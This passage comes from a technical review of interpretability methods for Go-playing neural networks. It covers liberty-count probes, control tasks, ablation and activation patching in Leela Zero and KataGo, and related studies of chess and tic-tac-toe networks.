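A network may gain little from distinguishing nine liberties from ten. It could have one pattern of activity for atari, another for two liberties and a third for many. A single weighted sum of its activations would then predict the count poorly. The researcher should therefore also fit a probe that chooses between categories such as 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more", with separate weights for each. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of probe for the puzzle game Sokoban.

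### What researchers have read from Go networks

Wu found the ko and territory detectors mentioned earlier by displaying single channels as heat maps over the board. The ko channel lit up in a position where a player had just captured in a ko. Chequered patterns covered the rest of its map, which Wu took as a clue to the shapes the channel responds to. A map from a later network, also trained only to predict moves, roughly marked each side's territory and showed that a white group in one corner was dead.

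These pictures show that a network can develop recognisable Go concepts without being trained on them directly. But Wu judged the channels by eye, and a channel that looks like a liberty count could be responding to something simpler, such as a common local shape. A picture of one channel would also not show a count spread over several channels.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) fitted linear probes to the activations of two Go networks. The probes predicted which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on a position. The comments came from about 10,000 games on the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed other players' games. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had more than 458,000 comments.

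Tomlin and colleagues fitted probes to every layer of two networks, one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained through self-play. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve. For "atari", this is the chance that the probe scores a random position whose comment mentions atari higher than a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

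| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| "ko" in the comment | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "atari" in the comment | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "eye" in the comment | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Average over all 30 terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average over four patterns on the board | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The terms were more predictable than a set of ordinary English words, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from a copy with random weights. Probes generally predicted them best from the later layers.

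But predicting that a commentator will write "atari" is different from reading a liberty count. Commentators often leave an obvious atari unmentioned, and they mention things that never happened in the game. The label describes a comment on the whole position, so it doesn't identify a chain or show whether other chains have two liberties or ten. A probe could score above 0.5 by detecting a close fight, where the word is more likely to come up. One of the ordinary English words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari", and no one would conclude from this that the networks represent that word.

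The imitation network's input also separates stones by their number of liberties, while ELF OpenGo's does not. If the probes relied on a liberty count, "atari" should have been easier to predict from the imitation network, but it was harder. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks differ in other ways, including playing strength.

The four patterns in the last row of the table are cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, which Tomlin and colleagues detected with rules instead of comments. Their ladder rule comes closest to a liberty count. It marks a chain's only liberty if playing there would give the chain exactly two liberties. Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns to predict. The researchers connect this to the trouble that Go programs have with ladders, but their rule only requires recognising an atari and working out the count after one more move, not following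 a ladder across the board. The probes may have struggled with the count after the move, because a network can represent the current count without representing the count after every possible move.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026), the newest related work, tests a language model's answers instead of its activations. It uses 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. A certain move gives atari in one position of each pair but not in the other, where the threatened group has an extra liberty. Chen, Deng and Paullada fine-tuned LoGos, a language model for Go, and asked it to label the move. It was right about both positions in only 14.6 per cent of pairs and answered "atari" for both in 58.1 per cent. It recognised 69.8 per cent of ataris against two-stone groups but 58 per cent of those against groups of five or more.

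These results don't show what Leela Zero or KataGo computes. But the pairs would be useful for testing a probe on those networks, because the true count changes while nearly everything else on the board stays the same. Most of the threatened groups are small, so the test would also need pairs with much larger chains.

### What can make a probe look better than it is

A probe that receives the activations for the whole board could do the counting itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve all of the input. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum of the numbers in one stone's vector greatly limits what it can compute, but doesn't remove the problem for small chains. After four convolutions, a stone's vector can contain information about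 the 9 by 9 square around it, and the probe might add up nearby empty points that the network never combines.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task that the probe can solve only by memorising. They tested probes that identified each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in a language network. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one each time the word appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The larger probe's success on the real task reveals less about the network, because that probe can do nearly as well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

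In Go, the control could assign a random liberty count to each 3 by 3 pattern around a stone and use the same count whenever the pattern recurs. If a probe learns these invented counts as easily as the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence that the network represents liberty counts. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked unselective on a control task even though the paper's other tests pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with the control. A Go network certainly retains local patterns, so a linear probe might do well on this control without much capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as leaving the question open, which seems right here too.

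The size of a chain also predicts its liberties. A straight line of *n* stones in open space has 2*n* + 2 liberties, so a network that represented only length would appear to count them. To test for this, the researcher can shuffle the counts among chains with the same number of stones and train a second probe on the shuffled counts. If the first probe is no more accurate than the second, it is probably predicting the counts from size. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control in language models, shuffling labels among states at the same position in a sequence.

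How full the board is could have a similar effect, since chains tend to have fewer liberties in crowded positions. As a control, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of the board game Hex, rearranges the contents of the cells in the same way on every board and trains the probe to predict the original labels. This control would suit Go because it would break up the chains without changing the number of stones.

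Probing KataGo requires a further control, because Wu included liberty counts up to three in its input, and a probe on an early layer may only find a copy of them. Fitting the same probe to the input shows how well it can predict liberty counts before the network has computed anything. The researcher should then report results separately for chains with four or more liberties. If the probe can distinguish four from eight on large chains, KataGo has computed something that its input doesn't contain.

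A probe can also score well on an untrained network. A convolution with random weights still mixes information from neighbouring points, and a probe may be able to extract a rough count from the mixture. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on a network with an untrained upper part and 96.6 per cent on a fully trained layer. Selectivity, which they measured with the control task, differed much more, at 20.6 points for the first and 31.4 for the second. For Go, the researcher should fit the same probe to several copies of the network with different random weights. These copies may do almost as well as the trained network on chains of two or three stones, so the researcher should compare them on long chains.

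### Which quantity does the probe read?

A probe that passes these controls could still be detecting something other than literal liberties. The choice of target can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In Othello, linear probes for black and white discs were barely more accurate on a trained network than on a random one (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022), but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) achieved high accuracy with the labels "mine" and "yours".

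For Go, the main candidates are the literal count, the sum of each stone's liberties, fighting liberties, and whether the group will live. They often go together, so the useful test positions are those where they differ. On the left is the corner group from the earlier discussion of fighting liberties, and on the right is a version with a second eye. The white stones around the outside are safe in both:

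```
    One eye               Two eyes
3   O O O O O O       3   O O O O O O
2   X X X X O O       2   X X X X O O
1   . X . O . O       1   . X . X O O
    A B C D E F           A B C D E F
```

Both black chains have liberties at A1 and C1. The table compares them with Black's chain of three stones in the race on the bottom edge:

| Chain | Literal count | Sum over stones | Fighting liberties | Life status |
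|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-edge race | 2 | 3 | 2 | Depends on who moves first |
| Corner, one eye | 2 | 4 | 3 | Dead |
| Corner, two eyes | 2 | 5 | White cannot capture it | Alive |

A researcher could train a probe only on chains for which the three numbers agree, such as straight chains whose liberties the opponent can fill directly. The probe's readings on other chains would then show which quantity it follows. Readings near 2 for all three chains above would favour the literal count, and readings of 3, 4 and 5 would favour the sum. With hundreds of such chains that the opponent can capture, the researcher could fit

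$$\hat y = \alpha + \beta_L L + \beta_S S + \beta_F F$$

where *L* is the literal count, *S* the sum and *F* the number of fighting liberties. If the probe reads literal liberties, *β*<sub>*L*</sub> should be close to 1 and the other two close to 0. A mixture would be harder to interpret, since the network might represent several of these quantities and the probe might combine them.

Fighting liberties are the hardest target to label because they depend on the defender's replies, so the labels need a proper search or an expert. In the position on the left, the correct count is three because Black would punish White for skipping the preparatory move at E1. If Black passed every turn, White could skip E1 and capture in two moves, C1 and A1, so a label made that way would be wrong.

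Life status is easier to label approximately, by having a strong program play out each position many times. KataGo learns to predict who owns each point at the end of the game, so its later layers almost certainly contain information about life status. Pairs such as the two corner groups are therefore essential for testing a liberty probe. If the probe's reading jumps when Black gains the second eye, it is probably responding to safety, because the number of liberties hasn't changed.

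### Following the count through the layers

Fitting a separate probe at every layer can help show how the network obtains a count. If stones pass running totals to each other, information about a distant liberty should travel along the chain by at most one stone per convolution. A folded chain can distinguish this from a method that reads straight across the board. Suppose the white stones here are safe:

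```
5   O O O O O O O O
4   O X X X X X X .
3   O X O O O O O O
2   O X X X X X X .
1   O O O O O O O O
    A B C D E F G H
```

Black's chain has two liberties, H4 and H2. The stones at G4 and G2 are two rows apart, but twelve steps apart along the chain. If the network passes totals from stone to stone, it can add the liberty at H2 to G2's total after one convolution, and needs about twelve more to pass it to G4. Filling H2 with a white stone should therefore lower the probe's reading at G4 only from about the thirteenth convolution onwards.

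A network that sends information across the white stones could respond sooner. It would still need information from B3, where the black stone joins the two arms into one chain, and that information takes at least five convolutions to reach G4. The researcher can check whether the network uses it by changing B3 to white, which leaves two chains with one liberty each. Filling H2 should then not change the reading at G4.

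This test works best on Leela Zero, because KataGo's input would mark every stone of the chain with the correct count from the start, and its global pooling can carry information across the board in one step.

If the network keeps running totals, the probe's reading on a long branching chain should also rise from layer to layer and then level off, while on a closed ring it should keep rising past the true count. If the reading on a ring stays correct but the value output still indicates that the ring is safe, a literal miscount is probably not the cause. The error might instead come from how the network evaluates eyes, or from a rule that walls around enemy stones are safe.

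Comparing layers by probe accuracy alone can be misleading. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of their language network than on the second, but more selective on the second. They suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe even if the network doesn't represent grammar there. Early layers of a Go network may similarly preserve local patterns better, so researchers have to repeat the controls at every layer.

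Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations layer by layer but did not fit a probe. They ran nine versions of a KataGo network, without search, on a closed ring from a real game. The two newest versions had trained on ring positions. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11, but from about layer 21 the two newest differed sharply from the others. They infer that the misjudgement probably arises in the later layers.

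At layer 26, two of the 256 channels stood out because they differed across the entire board between an older version and the newest one. Within the older version, they also differed between a closed ring and the same ring broken open. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was open on both boards.

This is good evidence that the two channels respond to rings, but they don't look much like a liberty count. A network would normally store a chain's liberty count at that chain's stones, whereas these channels changed everywhere on the board. Their sign also depended on whose turn it was, as one would expect from an estimate of who is winning. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may not start in these channels, since activations begin to differ in earlier layers. Fitting probes for liberty counts at layer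 11 and later could test whether an overcount appears on the closed ring before these two channels react.

Even a clear overcount would not show that KataGo's evaluation depends on it. Freeborn notes that probes mainly show that information is present, and that an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it. The layer where a probe works best may not be the best place to intervene. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) found that in a chess-playing network, probes were most accurate in later layers, but changing the activations worked best in earlier ones.

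## Can ablation and patching show that a count is used?

To find out whether a network relies on a liberty count that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the count inside the network while keeping the board the same. If the network's moves and evaluation don't change, it probably doesn't use the count, or it has another source for the same information.

### Replacing activations

Here is a chain of ten black stones between white stones that are safe. The points a and b are empty:

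```
O O O O O O O O O O O O
a X X X X X X X X X X b
O O O O O O O O O O O O
```

The chain's liberties are a and b. If White had a stone at b, the chain would be in atari and White could capture it by playing a.

Imagine that one of the network's channels holds the liberty count at each stone of the chain. An ablation overwrites this channel and measures how much the output changes. Researchers commonly choose one of three replacements:

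- Zero ablation writes 0 everywhere.
- Mean ablation writes the channel's average over many positions.
- Resampling ablation writes the channel's values from another position, and repeats this with many others. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this by running 25 inputs together and giving each one the activations of another.

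Zero ablation gives the later layers a count that never occurs in training, because a chain with no liberties never stays on the board. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score language models' answers, warns that zero ablation always takes a network outside its normal range. A large effect may therefore mean only that an impossible count disrupted the later layers.

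Mean ablation and resampling can also give different results. Suppose half the chains have one liberty and half have five, and the network reacts only to a count of one. The mean is three, so mean ablation never triggers the reaction, while resampling triggers it in half the runs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, because every replacement occurs naturally on some input.

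Both methods remove only information that varies among the reference positions, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If the chain is in atari in every reference position, the replacement still indicates atari, so the ablation would have little effect even if the network depended on the count. The reference positions therefore need chains with many different numbers of liberties.

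Activation patching replaces activations with ones saved from a run on another board, which the researcher chooses. For the chain above, the researcher runs the network on a second board, where White has a stone at b, and saves the activations of the five black stones nearest a. The researcher then runs the network on the first board, replaces the same five stones' activations at the same layer with the saved ones, and lets the run finish. If the network uses a count stored at those stones, the patch should raise the probability it gives to White's move at a, even though b is still empty.

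The point b is at least six steps from all five stones, so in Leela Zero the activations at those stones are identical on the two boards until the sixth convolution. If copying them before then changes the output, the experiment contains a mistake.

The usual measure of the effect is the recovery,

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{clean}}}{m_{\text{corrupted}}-m_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *m* is some output of the network, such as the logarithm of the probability of a move. The "clean" value comes from the first board, the "corrupted" value from the second, and the "patched" value from the first board after the copying. Suppose the move at a has a probability of 20 per cent on the first board, 90 per cent on the second and 50 per cent after patching. The natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.11 and −0.69, so

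$$R=\frac{-0.69+1.61}{-0.11+1.61}\approx 0.61$$

The patch has moved the output 61 per cent of the way from the first board's result to the second's.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because the two inputs can differ in only one respect. They also stress that the direction of copying can greatly change the result. For example, suppose a network counts both liberties and eyes too high on a closed ring, and treats the ring as safe if either count is high. Copying the correct liberty count from a cut ring into the closed ring wouldn't remove the error, because the eye count would still be too high. But copying the inflated liberty count into the cut ring would make that ring look safe. A researcher who tried only the first direction would wrongly conclude that liberties played no part.

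If the network needed both errors to judge the ring safe, correcting the liberty count alone would remove the mistake, but copying the inflated count into the cut ring wouldn't create it. Patching in both directions could therefore help distinguish Wu's proposal about liberties from his proposal about eyes.

Path patching limits a change to one chosen later component and leaves everything else to run as before, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything that later layers compute from the changed activations. Path patching can therefore show whether a liberty count affects the value output directly or only through a later channel that marks groups as dead. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that with ordinary patching, a component that passes a signal on can look the same as one that only strengthens or weakens it.

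### How Leela Zero spots a ladder breaker

The most thorough causal study of a Go network appears to be Haoxing Du's work on how Leela Zero reads ladders, published in 2023. Du carried it out as an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In this ladder, Black is chasing the white stone at C5:

```
    Start                     Just before the capture
6   . . X X . . . .       6   . . X X . . . .
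5   . X O . . . . .       5   . X O O X . . .
4   . . . . . . . .       4   . . X O O X . .
3   . . . . . . . .       3   . . . X O O X .
2   . . . . . . . .       2   . . . . X O O X
1   . . . . . . . .       1   . . . . . X O .
    A B C D E F G H           A B C D E F G H
```

Black gives atari at C4, and White runs to D5, which leaves the white chain with two liberties. Black gives atari again at E5, White runs to D4, and this continues until White's nine stones reach the edge with H1 as their only liberty. If White had started with a stone at G2, known as a ladder breaker, the fleeing stones would have connected to it and had three liberties, so Black couldn't have kept giving atari.

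Du generated 50 pairs of positions with Black to move. The two boards in each pair were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. She ran Leela Zero's 40-block network on them without search. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one, averaged on a logarithmic scale. She then copied activations from the boards with breakers into runs on the boards without them.

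Path patching is simplest when each block just adds something to its input. With three such blocks, information can go through each block or skip it, which gives eight routes. Leela Zero complicates this by setting negative numbers to zero after each addition. Du therefore rewrote what the block adds as

$$\tilde F(x)=\max(0,\,x+F(x))-x$$

The block's output is then exactly *x* + *F̃*(*x*), and *F̃* equals *F* wherever the sum was not negative. Describing the network this way doesn't change its results.

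Copying channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 (each layer is one residual block) gave a recovery of 79.9 per cent. The next most important channel, 244, gave 15.7 per cent. Based on the average figures, patching channel 118 would lower the ladder move's probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent, while patching channel 244 would lower it to about 27 per cent. Channel 118 contains only 1,805 numbers in those five layers, out of about 3.7 million across all channels in all 40 layers.

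A patch can also lower a move's probability by damaging the network. If the damage made all 362 moves equally likely, the recovery would be more than 200 per cent, so a figure near 80 isn't conclusive by itself. But the copied activations came from nearly identical boards, and when Du tested the channels one at a time, most others had much less effect, with 104 of the 256 below 1 per cent. Copying channel 118 in the other direction would be a stronger check, because random damage is unlikely to raise a move from 3.4 per cent to nearly 40.

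The result is good evidence of an early bottleneck. Du found that the first five or so layers produce information that the later ones use, and that most of the breaker's effect passes through this one channel. In one of her examples, information about the breaker takes at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and the channel's activations on the two boards differ sharply by layer 4. The network therefore detects the breaker about as early as its convolutions allow. The layers before layer 10 have almost no direct effect on the policy output and instead affect it through many later layers.

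However, when Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely but channel 118 looked almost the same, so the channel does not detect ladders. It seems to mark a stone that could break a ladder, while some other part of the network detects whether there is one. A channel that affects captures could similarly encode information about nearby stones without encoding a liberty count.

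Du also tried to find out how the network computes channel 118. She identified 154 layer-channel pairs that help form it: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they gave a recovery of only 31.5 per cent, about two-fifths of the channel's own effect. The location of the bottleneck is therefore much clearer than how the network computes it.

Patching shows which components matter, but not what rule they follow. Those 154 components could carry out one procedure spread over many channels, or they could be a collection of heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, cites evidence that networks can solve even tasks as systematic as arithmetic with many heuristics and no general algorithm.

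The ladder pairs couldn't have revealed a liberty count in any case. The breaker stands some distance ahead of the fleeing chain, so the chain has the same liberties on both boards. A channel that held only this chain's count would have the same activations on both, and copying them from one board to the other would change nothing. A test for a count would need pairs of boards on which the chain has different numbers of liberties.

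A group in a residency programme at Redwood also attempted that problem. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis about running totals, Du wrote that the group had studied a question related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far". She still thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works. Two of the residents, Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh, did preliminary work on how Leela Zero saves a chain from atari. Du suggested focusing on moves that raise the count from one liberty to three, since a rise from one to two is essentially the start of a ladder. No results on liberties seem to have followed. Because the project was short and unfinished, it provides little evidence about whether there is a counting procedure to find.

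### The ring channels in KataGo

KataGo offers a more specific target, because Wang and colleagues have already found channels that respond to closed rings. Their comparison of nine versions of KataGo, mentioned in the previous section, centred on the version that their adversary had beaten. Four of the others were older and four were newer. For each layer *l*, they measured how far another version's activations *a*′ were from that version's activations *a*:

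$$D_l=\frac{\max|a'_l-a_l|}{\max|a_l|}$$

The division matters because activations grow through the network, so the raw differences would grow too. By this measure, the newest version was clearly different around layer 16, before the sharper break at about layer 21. Averaging the differences within each channel first also put the break at layer 21. The two newer versions that had not trained on rings had also trained for longer than the central one, but they changed much less. The difference therefore probably comes from the ring positions and not from the additional training.

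Two or three channels stood out at layer 26, most clearly the two that Wang and colleagues label M4 and K15. Breaking the ring changed these channels in two pairs of boards with a doomed ring and, less strongly, in one pair with a safe ring.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody copied the channels from one run to another and measured the effect on KataGo's evaluation. The two boards with doomed rings also receive very different evaluations, so any channel that reflects who is winning should differ between them. The fainter difference for the safe ring fits that explanation, since opening a safe ring should change the evaluation less. The control pair, in which the ring was open on both boards, shows that moving a stone isn't enough to change the channels. It doesn't rule out the explanation, because it doesn't include a change in evaluation without a change in the ring.

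If an earlier layer had already marked the ring as safe, KataGo's global pooling could spread that information over the whole board and produce the late pattern seen in M4 and K15. The activity in the two channels would then be a result of the error, although later layers might still depend on it to pass the error on.

The layer-by-layer comparison can't locate the start of the error with much confidence, because it uses the largest difference in each layer, and a small early difference can matter greatly if later layers amplify it. Wang and colleagues nonetheless suggest M4 and K15 as a place for targeted interventions. The first step should be to collect more pairs, since there are only three with a closed ring, plus one control.

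### Patching the ring channels

The experiment would run the older KataGo version without search on a few hundred pairs of closed and cut rings. In each pair, the ring should be doomed on both boards, with the same player to move. The researcher would copy the layer 26 activations at M4 and K15 from the cut ring's run into the closed ring's run, then do the reverse.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning would be a poor measure of the effect, because it barely moves when the network is very confident. The network first computes an unrestricted score for winning and another for losing, and converts them to probabilities afterwards. The difference between these scores is a better measure. Suppose it is 4.6 in favour of the ring's owner on the closed board and −2.2 on the cut board. These correspond to winning chances of about 99 and 10 per cent. If copying the channels lowers the difference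 to 1.2, then

$$R=\frac{1.2-4.6}{-2.2-4.6}=0.5$$

If the researcher uses probabilities instead, the recovery is about 25 per cent, because the winning chance would have fallen only to 77 per cent. The experiment should also check whether KataGo changes its prediction of who will own the ring's points, since a patch could also lower KataGo's winning chance just by lowering its evaluation of the rest of the board.

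Patching experiments need a control for the choice of donor. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) includes one in its tests of a language model trained to choose moves on a board. It used 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. Copying the activations at layer 25 of 28 from one board to the other changed the model's answer to the donor board's best move in 66 pairs. The model gave that answer in 10 pairs without patching and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 left its behaviour unchanged. For KataGo, similar controls would be to copy channels M4 and K15 from unrelated positions, and to copy two other channels from the correct donor.

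A further control would use pairs of boards in which a large branching chain, with no ring, is alive on one board and dead on the other. If copying M4 and K15 between these boards also transfers the evaluation, the channels probably carry a general judgement about who is winning. If copying works only for rings, they more likely carry something specific to rings. If it has no effect on either kind of chain, they may accompany the error without causing it. That last conclusion would require patching in both directions, because another channel might carry the same information.

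The researcher could then work backwards from layer 26, copying activations only at the stones that the closed and cut rings share. If copying them at layer 15 corrected the evaluation and also removed the difference in M4 and K15, the network would depend on something already present at the ring's stones by layer 15. Path patching could test whether this information reaches the value output mainly through the two channels. These tests would not show that the information is a liberty count, because a stone's activations also contain information about eyes, connections and nearby enemy stones.

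To test the count itself, the researcher could change only the part of the activations that a liberty probe reads. Suppose a linear probe with weights *w* reads *ŷ* liberties from a stone's activations *h*. The smallest change that makes it read *c* instead is

$$h' = h+\frac{(c-\hat y)\,w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If the probe reads 12 liberties on a ring that has only 2, the researcher can set the reading to 2 at every stone of the ring. Changing it at a single stone wouldn't be enough, because neighbouring stones could pass the old count back in the next layer. A network that uses the count should now treat the ring as in danger. Setting the reading to 1 should also make the network give much more weight to moves that capture or save the ring. The reverse edit, raising the reading on a cut ring from 2 to 12, should make the network treat the doomed chain as safer.

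Researchers need to compare these edits with random changes of the same size. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* found that changing a model's activations along a direction related to whose turn it was left the output intact, while equally large random changes disrupted it. The model's middle layers contained that direction, but the model didn't use it to compute its move. A probe could likewise read a liberty count accurately even if the network doesn't use that count to compute its move.

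### Limits of interventions

A patched run can combine activations that no real board would produce together. In the ten-stone example, the five stones nearest a would carry activations from a chain in atari, while the other five would carry activations from a chain with two liberties. The next layers may process this contradiction in ways that reveal little about how they process ordinary positions. Copying all ten stones' activations would reduce the mismatch but not remove it, because the point b would still be empty.

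The result can also depend on the type of replacement, which is why *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, used six kinds of intervention. If zero ablation of a supposed liberty channel ruins KataGo's output but resampling has no effect, the channel probably doesn't carry the count, and the zeros may have disrupted the network for another reason.

Networks can also compensate for a missing component. *The Hydra Effect* describes this in language models, where later components partly make up for one that a researcher has removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70 per cent. At that rate, an ablation that would otherwise change KataGo's score by 2 would change it by only 0.6. KataGo's input includes small liberty counts, and its residual blocks can carry them forward, so they are an obvious potential backup. Removing a count that the network computes for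 itself might therefore have little effect until the researcher removes the input's count too.

Other components work against the main effect. In the ladder study, some of Leela Zero's late layers made the network less confident about a ladder that worked. Du suggested that these layers might keep the network from becoming overconfident. A researcher who leaves out such components can get a high recovery, even above 100 per cent, without having found everything that supports the behaviour.

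Direction also matters, because a network need not treat a pattern and its rotated copy alike. Du studied ladders running from the upper right to the lower left, and her colleagues found similar early channels for the other three directions. Copying one of these channels may therefore have a large effect on one ladder and almost none on the same ladder rotated 90 degrees.

Running totals would probably have the same property, since Wu's proposal gives each direction its own messages. In the ten-stone chain, information about b has to travel west to reach the stones near a, so removing only the eastbound messages would leave that information intact. Each pair of boards should therefore appear in all eight rotations and reflections. By default, KataGo's search code averages the policy output over these versions of the board, which can hide differences between them, but a single run of the network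 does no such averaging.

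## What have studies of other game networks found?

Nobody seems to have traced a liberty count through a Go network, but researchers have looked for comparable computations in networks that play chess, tic-tac-toe, Othello and the puzzle game Sokoban. Some studies only read information from the network's activations. Others showed that the network uses this information, and one of the Sokoban studies identified many of the weights that compute it.

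### Looking ahead in chess

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) was one of the first studies of what such a network learns. According to the summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), McGrath and colleagues fitted simple probes for human chess concepts at every depth of the network and at many points in its training, then plotted where and when each concept appeared. The "bishop pair", the small advantage of still having both bishops, was clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have learned the concept by imitating people. But, like other probe results, these plots can't show whether the network uses the concept.

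The layers a network uses for a task can also change with its input. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer chess transformer that takes a player's rating as an input. He removed each attention head (a part that moves information between squares) in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads that mattered. For forks (here, moves that attack the king and queen at once), raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper, with the weights unchanged. The layers where a Go network handles ordinary chains may therefore differ from those where it handles unusual ones.

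Jenner and colleagues tested whether a chess network uses the information that a probe can read from it. They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess program, with search switched off. It is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 online puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle has a winning first move, an opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

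For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential square in each puzzle, apart from that one, the square they had changed and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The choice of first move therefore depended heavily on a square that wouldn't matter until two turns later.

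The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting just the one that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe modelled on this head identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

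These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in these puzzles. But the selection favoured positions where looking ahead would help, and also sacrifices, in which the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, up from 47 per cent before the selection. The effects were weaker in the rest of the selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't describe the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play.

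### Checking the steps in chess

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify more of the steps in a chess network's computation. Because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, they trained replacement layers. These approximate the layers of a newer Leela network using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

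For each selected feature, they wrote a rule describing what it seemed to detect and tested the rule on chess positions. Precision is the share of the feature's activations where the rule holds. Recall is the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
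| Squares that the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simplest features match their rules almost perfectly, while the tactical ones match less well. Lin and colleagues suggest that recall is low because their rules are broader than the features. If so, the network may use many features that each detect one kind of checkmate threat, which is closer to a collection of heuristics than to a general test for checkmate. The rules may also be wrong in places.

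The most interesting result for Go comes from a chess position in which the network chooses the wrong move. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gives a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. One of the network's features marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it is correctly inactive at h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7 from a square that the rook did defend, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. The network's move probabilities evidently depended on the rook's defence.

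They then looked for the reason the network did not give the checkmate a higher probability. Removing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6 per cent, even though that pawn seems irrelevant to the checkmate. Removing the pawn itself from the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations connected with the pawn.

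This is the kind of explanation that KataGo's errors about rings still lack, but the evidence for its last step is weak. Removing the pawn detector is almost the same as removing the pawn, so we would expect both to have the same effect, and this doesn't explain why the pawn matters. The researchers suggest that part of the effect passes through a feature for exchanging queens. But when they suppressed this feature at double strength, the checkmate's probability rose by only 3.6 of the 62 percentage points they were trying to explain.

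Across many positions, they also compared the 100 most influential features behind the network's first and second choices of move. On average, the two moves shared roughly 13 of their 100 features, or about 7 per cent of the distinct features in the two sets combined. The overlap rose to nearly 14 per cent when both moves started from the same square, so it may be low partly because the moves involve different squares. The low overlap doesn't show that the network evaluates each move by a different method.

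### When the network ignores what a probe can read

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* gives the clearest warning about probes. It studied three small language models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion) trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 positions, so the researchers could work out the best moves in all of them.

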